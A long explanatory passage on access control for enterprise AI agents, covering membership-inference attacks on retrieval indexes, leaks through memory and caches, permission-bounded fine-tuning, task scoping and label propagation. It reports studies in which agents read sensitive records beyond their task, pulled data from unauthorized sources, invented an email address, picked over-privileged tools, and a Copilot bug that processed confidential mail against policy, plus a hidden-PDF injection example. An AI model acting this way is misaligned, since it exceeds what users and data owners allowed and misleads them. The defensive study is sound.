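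Filtering first also requires the index to hold current permissions. If the index copies the access control lists every night, an employee who loses access to a document at noon can still find it until the next copy. Filtering first is still the better default, because filtering afterwards reveals hidden documents even when every permission is correct. Separate indexes are worth the trouble for the few compartments whose existence is secret, such as one for a planned acquisition.

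### Finding out what an index holds from its answers

An outsider who has a document may be able to work out, from the agent's answers alone, whether it is also in the company's index. This is called membership inference. Someone with a leaked memo could use it to check whether the memo is genuine, and a rival bidder could check whether a certain offer had reached the DEAL files.

*Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can use five questions to infer whether a document is in the index. The attacker's program writes questions about the document's beginning, middle and end, and puts a short summary of the document before each one so that the search will find the document. A separate language model then checks each answer against the document. An answer scores +1 if the document supports at least one of its sentences and −1 if the system replies that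 it doesn't know. The document's score is the average, so four supported answers and one "don't know" give (4 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0.6. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the document is in the index.

The researchers tested the attack on three public collections of research documents. For each collection, they used 1,000 documents that were in the index and 1,000 that were not. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen document from the index scores higher than a randomly chosen document from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

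| Model that answered the questions | NFCorpus | SCIDOCS | TREC-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi4-14B | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.893 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.935 | 0.936 | 0.801 |
| CommandR-7B | 0.973 | 0.984 | 0.860 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.836 | 0.799 | 0.757 |

To limit false alarms, the researchers set the threshold so that only 1 percent of absent documents were wrongly identified as present. The attack still identified between 31 and 91 percent of the documents in the index, depending on the model and collection. Common defenses, such as rewording the questions or adding noise to the answers, left the AUC at about 0.90 with Phi4-14B. GPT-4 recognized about 6 percent of the attack's questions as attacks. A detector built for the purpose caught more, but in the worst case it also flagged 88 percent of ordinary questions.

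*E-MIA* (Guan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) similarly turns the document into an exam with fill-in-the-blank, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and treats a high grade as evidence that the system has the document. The questions are hard to block because they look like ordinary reading comprehension.

Both attacks work only if the system retrieves the document and answers from it, so if a filter removed closed documents before the search, there would be nothing to detect. The danger is greatest where an agent searches with its own broad-access account and relies on the model to withhold what the user is not allowed to know. Membership tests are among the milder attacks on private collections. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, count 16 studies mainly about inferring or extracting private content, and some of the attacks in those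 studies recover the text itself.

A company can also use membership inference to check its own agent. Xu and colleagues list studies that have adapted the method for privacy audits. The manufacturer could place an invented memo in the LEGAL compartment and question the agent about it from an account without access. If the scores differ from those for a memo that was never in the index, the compartment leaks.

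### Memory and caches

Xu and colleagues treat an agent's memory as part of the store it searches, along with documents and databases. On that view, notes need the same separation as files. Suppose the head of personnel asks the agent to schedule the spring training courses, and the agent stores a note that the schedule omits the planner's plant because it is closing. If all users share one memory, the agent can retrieve that note when the planner asks about courses, and the permission filter on documents won't block it.

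The simplest remedy is to give each user a separate memory. This is somewhat less convenient because the agent cannot use what it learned with one colleague to help another. A shared memory can work if the agent stores each note under the label of the session that produced it and loads only notes whose labels the current user's label dominates. A note from a session at ⟨Restricted, {HR, LEGAL}⟩ would then never reach the planner.

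Caches, which are easier to overlook, store earlier results so that the system can answer a repeated request without redoing the work. Some also match questions that are similar in meaning. If the head of personnel asks what will change at the plant in February, and the planner asks a similar question an hour later, a cache that compares only the questions may send the planner the head of personnel's answer. The agent never runs a search for the planner, so no permission check takes place.

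The cache must therefore match the user's permissions as well as the question. Matching labels alone is not always enough, because two people with the same label can appear on different access control lists. Even a cache that stores no answers can leak information. If it saves the model's preliminary work on a long document, the next request that includes the same text gets a faster reply, and the user could infer that someone else has probably used the document recently. Separate caches for each compartment prevent this, but the system then has to repeat more work.

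### Models trained on company documents

A company may also fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on the company's documents so that it learns their vocabulary and style. The documents affect the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Nobody can filter the weights for each user as they would filter search results, because each document's influence is spread across them.

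Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper from Microsoft, propose a strict rule for such models. If the company has trained a model on a set of sensitive documents T, and Dᵤ is the set of documents that user u may open, then u may use the model only if

T ⊆ Dᵤ

A user may use a model only if they are entitled to every document it was trained on. This keeps compartments apart because no document closed to the user has affected the model's weights.

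The Microsoft researchers consider weaker measures inadequate. A filter on the model's output can look for salaries or account numbers, but it cannot detect whether a sentence derives from a document that the user is not allowed to open. Differential privacy, a training method, limits how much any one record can affect the model, but the limit loosens when several records contain the same secret. If one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, k records together can change it by up to e^(kε). With ε = 1, the limit is about 2.7 for one record and about 22,000 for ten. A secret such as the closure might appear in dozens of emails and plans, and adding enough noise to hide all of them together would leave the model of little use.

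Under this rule, giving more users access to a model can reduce the number of documents it may learn from. A model for the whole company can learn only from documents open to everyone, and a model trained on every document may have no permitted users. If an administrator names the users in advance, the software selects every document that all of them may open. Otherwise, it has to search for a good combination of users and documents.

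Bhatt and colleagues draw the permissions as a graph, with people on one side, documents on the other, and a line from each person to each document they may open. A biclique is a set of people and a set of documents in which every person may open every document. The company may train a model on the documents in any biclique and offer it to the people in that biclique. The software tries to maximize the number of people multiplied by the number of documents.

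No known method finds the best biclique quickly in every case, so Microsoft uses a shortcut. It treats each access control list as a possible group of users and collects all the documents open to the whole group. It then adds anyone else who may open all of those documents. It discards combinations below a minimum number of people or documents, and keeps the one where the number of people times the number of documents is largest.

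Take four documents with the access control lists {A,B,C}, {A,B}, {A,C} and {A}. The shortcut gives these results:

| Users of the model | Lists of the training documents | People × documents |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | {A,B,C} | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| A, B | {A,B,C}, {A,B} | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| A, C | {A,B,C}, {A,C} | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| A | All four | 1 × 4 = 4 |

Three combinations tie at 4, so the choice depends on the minimum number of users and documents required. With a minimum of three users, only the model for A, B and C remains, although it has the lowest product. With a minimum of three documents, only A can use the model. A minimum of two users and two documents still leaves a tie between B and C. The product also gives a canteen menu the same weight as an engineering manual. Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding weights for important users and documents.

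The shortcut can also miss the best combination. Suppose there are only two documents, with the lists {A,B,C} and {A,B,D}. A and B may open both, which gives 2 × 2 = 4. But {A,B} is not itself a list, so the software never checks it and returns a combination that gives only 3 × 1 = 3. The researchers expect such misses to be uncommon in large companies, where a few lists usually cover most documents.

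Microsoft offers customers an initial version of this method in a product called Copilot Tuning. Changing permissions remain a problem because a model retains information from its training documents. If the company removes B from the access list of one of those documents, it must withdraw the model from B or train another. The rule also depends on correct lists. If oversharing has opened a Restricted memo to all staff, the software will treat it as suitable for training a model that all staff can use.

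A company could train a separate model for each group, but the number of models would then multiply, as it does with separate indexes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this a severe obstacle once permissions become complex. In *Chain-of-Authorization*, they try to teach a single model to respect permissions instead.

### Whether a model can keep compartments apart itself

If a company could trust a model to keep secrets, it could put passages from every compartment into the context and tell the model to use only those the user may see. Holtzman and West (*Can You Keep a Secret?*, 2026) tested a simple version of this. They gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked it to write a short story. A second model then read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one written with a given word, which random guessing would get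 right half the time.

Although the secret word never appeared in any story, the reader chose correctly in 64 to 79 percent of trials for five of the seven models that wrote stories. One model whose secret was "violin" described an old stringed instrument and its bow. For the other two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reader was right 42 and 45 percent of the time, somewhat less often than chance. The secret apparently influenced their stories too, but in a way that misled the reader.

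Most models overcompensated when given a stronger instruction to avoid every theme or image connected with the secret word. When the word was "patience", one wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at high speed. The reader then picked the wrong story most of the time, so anyone who knew about the instruction could reverse the guess and recover much of the signal. The instruction did make the exact word much harder to name. In a separate test that allowed up to 20 guesses, the reader named it in 2 of 210 trials, down from 45.

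Larger models leaked more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) showed no detectable leak, but the reader was right 84 percent of the time with the 70-billion version. A second model family showed the same pattern, so we have little reason to expect greater size alone to solve the problem.

How much a secret leaks also depends on how much freedom the task allows. Short jokes leaked nothing, largely because the models told the same stock jokes whatever the secret was, and most models' five-paragraph essays leaked little. An agent with the closure memo in its context makes many more choices that could reveal the secret when it drafts the plant's plan for next year than when it only reports a maintenance date. The reader in the test had to choose between two possibilities, as does an employee who wonders whether the plant will close. One text is weak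 evidence, but if five texts each allowed an independent guess with 79 percent accuracy, the majority would be right about 93 percent of the time. Real guesses about the same secret would probably be less independent.

Training a model to respect permissions works better than instructing it, though not well enough to replace a filter. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) invented organizations with 20 roles and trained models to grant or refuse requests based on the asker's role. The best model on each of their two datasets judged about 90 percent of requests correctly, but those models granted 19 and 25 percent of the requests they should have refused, and many other models did worse.

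Nearly all the models recognized people from outside the organization. They had much more trouble when real employees asked for something that belonged to another role, which is the case compartments exist for. The researchers also tested requests in which the user falsely claimed to be the chief executive or to have special permission. One model handled 70 percent of these correctly, and 87 percent after training on similar tricks. The study did not cover retrieved documents or employees whose roles change after training.

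Li and colleagues tested a system that attaches permission labels to the user, the tools and each retrieved passage. Before it answers, the model must write out which permissions the request needs, which ones the user has, and whether they match. They report that unauthorized requests almost never succeeded. For permitted requests, accuracy on questions about supplied passages from one standard test was 2 to 7 percentage points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy was about the same on tasks that required the model to use tools.

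The comparison that the model writes out is a subset test, the same test that decides whether a person belongs to all of a document's compartments. Ordinary software can run this test exactly on any labeled passage before the model sees the text, so there is no reason to leave it to a model that sometimes gets it wrong. A refusal can also break separation, because if the agent answers "I cannot tell you this" only when the memo exists, the planner learns that the agent is withholding something. Training of this kind is more useful as a second line of defense, for example when a document has the wrong label and the filter lets it through.

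### The Copilot error of February 2026

A compartment can also be closed to an agent but open to the person it works for. Microsoft's customers can set a data loss prevention policy that stops Copilot from using mail and files with a chosen label, such as Confidential. In February 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot Chat had been summarizing mail labeled confidential despite such policies.

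According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the problem on January 21. In a February 3 notice, Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected, and a fix was on its way to customers by February 10.

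*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) makes clear that the mail was in the users' own folders, so this was not one employee reading another's messages. Microsoft said the error gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorized to see, as quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* objected that this missed the point, because the company's policy had not authorized the AI to process the mail.

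Both are right. The users were entitled to read the mail, but the company had not granted the agent access to it, and the agent should open only what both permissions cover. A company may want such a limit because text that an agent has read for one purpose can turn up in a draft for someone else. The users' permissions could not catch the error, since they correctly allowed the users to read the mail. Only the policy could keep the agent out of the messages, and it failed in two folders.

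A company can check for this kind of fault by putting a labeled test message in every folder and asking the agent about it. The Office 365 for IT Pros article describes a test, run after the fix had arrived, that used a sent message labeled Confidential about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. The policy is meant to work this way, as Microsoft states in its documentation that blocked items "still appear in the citations of the response". According to Microsoft, since July 2026 Copilot has also had a standard message for users who encounter restricted content.

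The notice helps a user who is allowed to open the message, because it explains why the summary is incomplete and where to look. The same reply to the planner about the closure memo would reveal that the memo exists. Companies therefore need to configure the two kinds of compartment differently. An agent may mention an item that is closed only to itself, but if an item is closed to the user, the agent must answer as if it did not exist.

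## Need-to-know as a limit set by the task

The planner's clearance and compartments stay the same whatever she is working on. Need-to-know depends on the task, so it can limit an agent to the data it needs to answer one question.

### Who decides, and about what

Under a second official definition, included in NIST's *need-to-know* entry, "an authorized holder of official information" decides whether someone has a need to know, so the person who wants the information cannot decide. The definition in Obama's executive order doesn't name who decides. The decision must also concern particular information. An executive order in the Federal Register's *Access to Classified Information* (1995) uses a different term, "need for access", for a finding that an employee requires a certain level of classified information. An employee can need Secret material in general and still have no need to know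 what is in a given Secret file.

Jonathan Pollard's case shows what can happen when officials ignore that difference. Pollard was a Navy analyst responsible for the United States and the Caribbean, but he easily obtained documents on the Middle East from several intelligence agencies. He sold classified material to Israeli intelligence.

The word "need" is a little misleading, because need-to-know depends on a decision about who should be told, even when the information would help someone do their job. The planner is scheduling March production at a plant that will close in February. She would do her job better if she knew about the closure, but the board has decided not to tell her yet.

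In a company, whoever is responsible for the data decides which tasks require it. The head of purchasing, for example, might decide that production planners need the dates of service contracts. That decision can cover a whole kind of task, because an agent would be unusable if someone had to rule on every question. It can't rest on a planner's request alone, because she may want information that her assigned work doesn't require.

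### Five rules that resemble need-to-know

Several other rules often give the same result as need-to-know. The manufacturer has a case in which each of them gives a different one.

| Rule | What it settles | Case in which need-to-know differs |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | Whether the company trusts a person with information up to a level | A lawyer cleared to Restricted and admitted to HR and LEGAL is handling a lawsuit at another plant. He has no need to know about the closure. |
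| File permission | Whether the system will open a file for a person | Any employee may open the calendar holds with the outplacement firm. The planner does not need them to schedule maintenance. |
| Least privilege | Which permissions a program needs for what it is doing | An agent decides to work out the visits from every technician's calendar, and gets read access to those calendars only. The task did not require them, because the maintenance calendar has the dates. |
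| Purpose limitation | Whether a use of personal data fits the purpose for which the company collected it | A personnel clerk counts sick days at the plant. Reading the medical notes would still be personnel administration, but the count does not require them. |
| Search relevance | How closely a passage matches a question | The closure memo matches the planner's question about the presses in March. Nobody has decided that she requires it. |

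File permissions can also be too narrow. When the board assigns a payroll clerk to calculate severance pay, she needs the closure memo, even if nobody has added her to its access control list yet.

Least privilege comes closest to need-to-know, and the difference lies in the plan. Zhou and Zhang point out that even a perfect match between permissions and plan grants too much if the plan is needlessly intrusive. Let A(π) be the permissions that plan π requires and G the permissions already granted. They recommend that the agent look among the plans that would do the job well enough for one that satisfies

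A(π) ⊆ G

and ask for more only if there is none. The maintenance calendar passes this test, while the plan that uses every technician's calendar would need a larger grant.

Purpose limitation comes from data protection law, and its weakness is that organizations choose the purpose. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit et al., 2026) observes that companies tend to define purposes broadly, for example as "improving services". The paper describes agents as an opportunity to tie the limit to the task that a user has authorized. An agent receives its task in writing, so software can compare the task with each document the agent tries to open.

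### The friction argument

Companies managed without such a limit for a long time. The usual explanation for why they no longer can is that searching used to be hard work:

1. Many companies leave sensitive files open to people who have no use for them.
2. Few of those people ever found the files, because searching was slow and tedious.
3. The loose permissions therefore did little harm.
4. An agent searches everything its user may open, within seconds, and does not tire.
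5. Permissions that did little harm before can therefore do a lot of harm now.

Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of Zenity, a startup that polices AI agents inside companies, made this argument to Fortune in December 2026. John reports that Bargury said companies had assumed "enough friction would deter overly curious humans". The article starts with a comedy sketch in which an employee named Brenda asks Copilot for help with her quarterly goals. Copilot finds a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around her job ending in February. Bargury says he has seen many real cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it, but the article identifies none of them.

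Friction deterred people who went looking for secrets, but an agent can expose an overshared file to an employee who, like Brenda in the sketch, wasn't looking for it.

There is good evidence that permissions are loose. Syskit's *State of M365 governance report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 327 IT and security decision-makers at American and British organizations with at least 500 employees. Syskit sells governance software for Microsoft 365, the office suite that includes Copilot, and the research firm Censuswide ran the survey between May and July 2026. Of the respondents, 58 percent said that confidential content was open to departments that should not see it, while 91 percent were confident that AI would show users only what they are authorized to see. Both can be true, because an agent that follows the permissions exactly will show that content to the wrong departments.

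*Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports from the same survey that 76 percent of organizations had deployed or piloted an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data. Only 43 percent had completed a thorough review of permissions and oversharing beforehand, and the rest had done a partial review or none. Only 22 percent had a formal policy on what agents may access. Another vendor, ShareGate, found that about half of its respondents had completed an organization-wide review, according to HRD's *AI governance gap exposes sensitive Microsoft 365 data*.

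The evidence that agents have increased the harm is weaker. In a survey reported by PPC Land, 47 percent of 193 people working for companies that manage other firms' IT reported an AI-related data exposure or near miss at a client within the past year. The survey's sponsor, Augmentt, sells governance tools. The figure combines near misses with real exposures, and one respondent may look after many clients, so it doesn't give the share of companies affected.

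It is doubtful that loose permissions did little harm before companies used AI agents. In Syskit's survey, 90 percent of organizations had confirmed or suspected an incident linked to misconfiguration or excessive access in the past two years, though the published figures do not separate incidents that involved AI. The argument still holds, because it depends only on the weaker claim that agents increase the harm. A company could test that claim in its own audit logs by comparing how many people opened an overshared file before it deployed an agent with how many received passages from the file afterwards. Almost every organization in the survey keeps such logs, but only 27 percent actively review them with alerts.

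A permission review would close the files that should never have been open, but it would not help with the four Internal records that point to the plant closure, because their permissions are correct. Friction protected those records too, but the planner's agent could still collect all four after a perfect review.

### How much agents read beyond the task

If agents took only what a task required, broad permissions would matter less. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 1,182 cases with invented records in 16 areas, including healthcare, finance and human resources. For each case, the researchers fixed in advance the smallest set of sources and data fields that would complete the task, excluding anything useful only for confirmation. The agent could always finish within that set, and nobody attacked it. In one case, the agent needs two laboratory values.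 It can request only those fields or the whole patient record, which also contains a national identity number and a home address.

All ten models sometimes read sensitive information beyond the minimum needed for the task. The rate ranged from 7 percent of cases for the smallest Llama model to 52 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Models that completed more tasks tended to do so more often, with a rank correlation of 0.82. None of the ten is among the strongest models of late 2026, so current rates may differ, but this correlation gives no reason to expect more capable models to read less sensitive information than these did.

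Excess reading can lead to disclosure later because the text stays in the agent's context. After each task, the researchers switched off the agent's tools and asked a follow-up question about a sensitive fact. The models disclosed it in 17 to 58 percent of cases, including some in which the researchers had detected no excess reading.

The researchers then added an instruction against unnecessary reading to five of the models.

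| Model | Excess reading without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.6% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.4% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.6% | 11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.2% | 36.5% |

Between 57 and 76 percent of the original rate remained. Warnings inside the documents were even less reliable. Under follow-up questioning, five of the ten models disclosed more in cases where the sensitive text carried a confidentiality marker than in cases where it didn't, by at least 3 percentage points. Only three disclosed less by that margin. The two groups contained different cases, so the marker may not have caused the increase. Still, a company can't rely on a "Confidential" label to make a model stop reading.

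### When the permitted sources lack the answer

An agent is most likely to look beyond its permitted sources when one of them has a gap. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with agents that fill in web forms for job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical intake. The user gave the agent a summary document that lacked one required item. The agent could also reach more sensitive sources, such as account pages and medical files, which the user had not authorized it to use. The website suggested that extra information would be helpful but contained no hidden instructions. The study ran six models in three agent frameworks, ten times per combination.

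The average rate of unauthorized disclosure was about 37 percent. This rate measures how much off-limits information the agents submitted when they completed the form, not the share of runs with a leak. It combines a score of 36.2 percent for the user's own data with one of 38.6 percent for data about other people, such as relatives and travel companions.

When the researchers put the missing item into the summary, the share of runs that completed the task without unauthorized disclosure rose from 10 to 31 percent. But agents didn't always respond to the gap by turning to other sources. In the job application, three models invented an email address. In the travel booking, several models disclosed more once the summary was complete, apparently because the website's suggestions then influenced them more.

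Strict instructions about which sources the agent could use raised the share of compliant successes to only 23 percent, and agents then completed just 30 percent of their tasks. A separate check worked much better. Before submission, another model compared every optional field with the summary and cleared whatever the summary didn't support. In a test of three models, this cut disclosure of the user's own data from 32.4 to 1.2 percent and of other people's data from 43.9 to 1.4 percent, while task completion stayed at 65 percent. But the check did not stop the agents from reading the sensitive sources, and GPT-5.4 sometimes put sensitive details into required fields, which the check didn't cover.

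Cheong and colleagues conclude that least privilege is not sufficient. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the agents' limits existed only in their instructions and the agents could still open the forbidden sources. A company could prevent this kind of escalation by blocking access to those sources, but it would also have to deal with invented answers. If the maintenance calendar has no entries for March and the agent can't look further, it should tell the planner that it found no entries and could not check why.

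Failures affect the choice of tools in much the same way. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* describes a test in which every available tool can do the job, so only the agent's preference explains its use of a more powerful one. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that such choices are common across eleven models and become more frequent after a tool fails. Showing the agent how powerful each tool is reduced the problem on every model where it occurred at a measurable rate, but an agent may still ignore that information when it is struggling to finish.

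### Enforcing the limit outside the model

A company can enforce a task limit with a scope, a lease and a check. The scope is the data owner's standing decision about what data a type of task requires. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the workflow's owner, not the agent, set the scope with a data steward or another expert. The lease is a short-lived grant of access for one request. The check is an ordinary program that runs before every read and always gives the same result for the same input.

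For maintenance planning, the manufacturer's scope might contain the maintenance calendar and three fields of each service contract: the machine, the supplier and the dates. When the planner asks her question, the software issues a lease for the presses at her plant that expires after ten minutes. Let U be everything she may open, S the scope and L the lease. Until the lease expires, the agent may read an item d only if

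d ∈ U ∩ S ∩ L

As in the earlier designs, this is the overlap between the user's permissions and the agent's grant, but the grant is now S ∩ L. The check allows the contract's end date but blocks its price and the calendar holds with the outplacement firm. The planner can't widen the scope by describing her task more ambitiously, because her words affect only the lease.

Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, built a system called IntentCap that issues and checks such leases. A language model proposes a lease, and a deterministic checker decides whether to accept it. Each part of the lease may come from only one kind of source. The user's request supplies the goal and the permitted targets, workflow instructions supply the procedure, tool descriptions supply the available operations, and retrieved text supplies only data. In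 one example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and file a report in a named code repository. Hidden text in one PDF names a different repository. The checker refuses a lease for that repository because the user's request doesn't name it.

The researchers replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four existing test collections, and IntentCap wrongly accepted none. In a separate test of usefulness, it covered all 3,813 legitimate actions. When the researchers merged the four kinds of source into one trusted context, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94 percent. Most of the protection therefore comes from keeping the sources separate. This separation prevents a sentence in a service contract from adding the recruiting system to the planner's agent's lease.

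A replay uses recorded events, so no attacker could adapt to the checker. The researchers have not yet tested attacks on the model that writes the leases, or measured the delay. Their collections are mostly actions such as sending and changing things, and judging these is easier than judging whether a question requires a certain document.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) measured how well software can make that judgment from the wording of a task. He used 600 tasks at an invented company and 15 permissions, each weighted from 1 to 3 by risk. Limiting an agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9 percent of the weighted total. When a small language model also predicted which permissions each task needed, the reduction rose to 84.4 percent.

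But the small model withheld at least one required permission in 21 percent of the test tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that a deployable system must keep this below 10 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, came closer at 11 percent, but it granted an unnecessary permission in 42 percent of tasks, compared with 23 percent for the small model. The permissions were also coarse. A single permission to read the database accounted for a quarter of the small model's unnecessary grants. The manufacturer's planner would need that permission to see a contract date, but it would also let her agent read the rest of the database.

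### What strict and loose access cost American intelligence

Those wrongly blocked tasks illustrate the main objection to need-to-know for agents, which is that an agent often can't know what it needs before it has looked. Zhou and Zhang list incomplete plans as a basic difficulty of agent access control, since the agent may discover a necessary source only after reading another. If the manufacturer had limited maintenance questions to the maintenance calendar, the agent would have reported that there were no visits in March. The explanation was in the purchasing database, so the planner might have assumed that nobody had entered the visits yet.

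This objection was raised before AI. According to the Center for American Progress' *911 commission puts spotlight on secrecy*, need-to-know assumes that officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. Officials could not do this before the attacks of September 11, 2001. In early 2000 the CIA learned that one future hijacker had an American visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not have either man put on a watchlist until August 2001.

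The 9/11 Commission called for incentives to share information, noting that officials risked punishment for disclosing too much but not for sharing too little. In 2004, Congress passed a law that required agencies to share terrorism information effectively, as the Center for Public Integrity recounts. The written rules were probably not the whole cause of the failure to share information. In a monograph that the Federation of American Scientists describes, the Commission's staff disputed the attorney general's claim that Justice Department memos from 1995 were to blame.

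A leak in 2010 showed the harm that relaxing need-to-know can do. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 State Department cables from a classified network and gave them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them that November. Manning had the clearance and the network access, but no assigned task required cables from embassies all over the world. Manning used a simple download program, so the effort of opening each cable by hand offered no protection. The State Department then cut the network off from its cable database, which also shut out people who had used it properly.

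The arguments for need-to-know and for "need-to-share" conflict less than they seem to. Supporters of need-to-know cite the Manning leak, and supporters of need-to-share cite the September 11 attacks. But the 9/11 Commission had recommended controlling access to data rather than to the whole network, and Manning could take so much because access to the network brought access to the cables.

The incentives the Commission described also apply to data owners in companies. The head of purchasing will get the blame if the agent reveals a contract, but nobody will complain to her about an answer that lacked one, so she is likely to set the scope too narrowly. The company can counter this by recording every refused read and having someone else review the list. Noyan's system has a mode that records what it would have blocked without blocking it, and a company could use that mode for a few weeks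 before enforcing anything.

### Staged access

An agent that doesn't know what access it needs can start with a little and ask for more. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing the agent to explore within limits and use what it finds to look for a plan that fits its current grant. The agent would have to request approval separately for any larger grant.

American intelligence agencies adopted a similar division for people. Under *Information Sharing and Audit Data*, staff have a "responsibility to discover" information that may help their mission and a "responsibility to request" it, and those who hold it have a "responsibility to provide" it. The directive *ICD 504* requires agencies to describe their data in a shared catalog, although data exempt from discovery can go into a separate inventory. If a holder refuses a request, the two sides can use the procedure in *Sensitive Review Board and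 Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process* (2009), issued by ODNI, the office that oversees the agencies.

An agent can search descriptions first in the same way. The planner's agent would see that the purchasing database has a table of service contracts with an end-date field, and would request that field for the presses. The patient record in the test by Zhang and colleagues also works this way. The agent can list the field names without seeing any values, then ask for the two it needs.

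Descriptions can also reveal secrets, however. A catalog entry called "Plant closure: dismissals" would reveal everything important to the planner, so the company has to hide the closure memo's description and text from her. Even a harmless-looking title like "Meeting with outplacement firm" reveals nearly as much as the calendar hold itself. The agent should therefore search only descriptions from systems that the data owner has put in scope, or the owners should keep titles vague.

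Approval also takes time. The planner can't approve a larger grant for herself, and the owner may need a day to answer a question the agent could have settled in seconds. Zhou and Zhang propose reusing an approval as long as its conditions hold and grouping related requests into one. This should work well for routine questions, which repeatedly involve the same few fields.

It works less well for the planner's second question, whether anything else is due to change at the plant in February. Her agent would send separate requests to the people responsible for recruiting, facilities, calendars and purchasing, and each would see only one harmless record. A recruiter who considered only whether the paused openings are sensitive would approve the request, but one who applied need-to-know strictly would refuse it, because none of the planner's tasks requires knowing about them.

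## Labelling what the agent writes and deciding who may read it

An agent that is allowed to read a document can repeat its contents in an answer, and that answer starts out with no label. People who write from classified sources create the same problem. The United States addresses it with derivative classification, in which the writer carries the sources' markings over to the new document.

### What a human writer does with the markings

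Suppose a clerk in the personnel department writes a two-paragraph note. The first paragraph draws on an Internal page about training courses and the second on a Restricted file about dismissals. Under rules like those in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification and Markings*, she would mark the first paragraph Internal, mark the second paragraph and the whole note Restricted, and attach a list of her sources. A colleague can later use the paragraph marks to copy out the first paragraph for people who may not read the second.

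To do the same, an agent would need the marking of every passage it reads, and it would have to list its sources and mark both the whole answer and each paragraph. Ordinary software hands the passages to the model and can record which ones it handed over, so it can do all of this except mark the paragraphs. The clerk knows which file she had open when she wrote a sentence, but the software can record only that both passages were in the model's context.

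The list of sources can also reveal restricted information, as the titles in a catalog can. Under the regulations, a subject line or link is marked according to what its own words reveal, regardless of what the document it refers to contains.

The regulations require the markings on an email reply to reflect the entire string of messages and attachments, including any that the writer ignored, so nobody has to work out which source influenced which sentence. An agent can likewise mark its output to reflect everything in its context.

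### The join rule and rising labels

The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the lowest label that dominates both. It has the higher of the two levels and every compartment that appears in either label:

⟨L₁, C₁⟩ ⊔ ⟨L₂, C₂⟩ = ⟨max(L₁, L₂), C₁ ∪ C₂⟩

Under the join rule, an answer's label is the join of the labels of everything in the context. This can produce a label that none of the sources had. For example, a summary of both the pay review ⟨Confidential, {HR}⟩ and an acquisition paper ⟨Restricted, {DEAL}⟩ gets the label ⟨Restricted, {DEAL, HR}⟩. The head of personnel may read the pay review and the finance manager may read the acquisition paper, but neither may read the summary.

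Suppose the head of personnel asks the agent to announce the room for a training course in a channel labeled ⟨Internal, ∅⟩. The agent finds the room on an Internal page, then opens a Restricted HR file to see who is coming.

| What the agent reads | Label of the source | Label of the context afterward | May it post to the channel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training page | ⟨Internal, ∅⟩ | ⟨Internal, ∅⟩ | Yes |
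| The HR file | ⟨Restricted, {HR}⟩ | ⟨Restricted, {HR}⟩ | No |
| The canteen menu | ⟨Public, ∅⟩ | ⟨Restricted, {HR}⟩ | No |

After the second step, the ban on writing down keeps the agent from posting even the room number, which came from the Internal page. Reading something harmless afterwards doesn't lower the context's label, because the join of two labels dominates both. The label can only fall if someone decides to lower it. The agent could have avoided the problem by posting the room number before it opened the HR file, or by using a separate session for the file.

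Labels rise quickly when an agent reads a lot. If 2 percent of the passages it might retrieve are Restricted and it reads 30 of them, the chance that at least one is Restricted is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent. With 100 passages, it is about 87 percent. These figures treat each passage as an independent draw, whereas real searches return clusters of related passages. Yet the rule never raises a label above what the sources require, so a summary of the four Internal records about the plant gets an Internal label.

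Microsoft's Copilot already follows a simple version of the rule in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook. In Microsoft's example, a user drafts a proposal from a financial analysis labeled Highly Confidential and a competitive brief labeled Confidential, and Copilot labels the draft Highly Confidential. If Copilot can't apply the label, it doesn't add the text.

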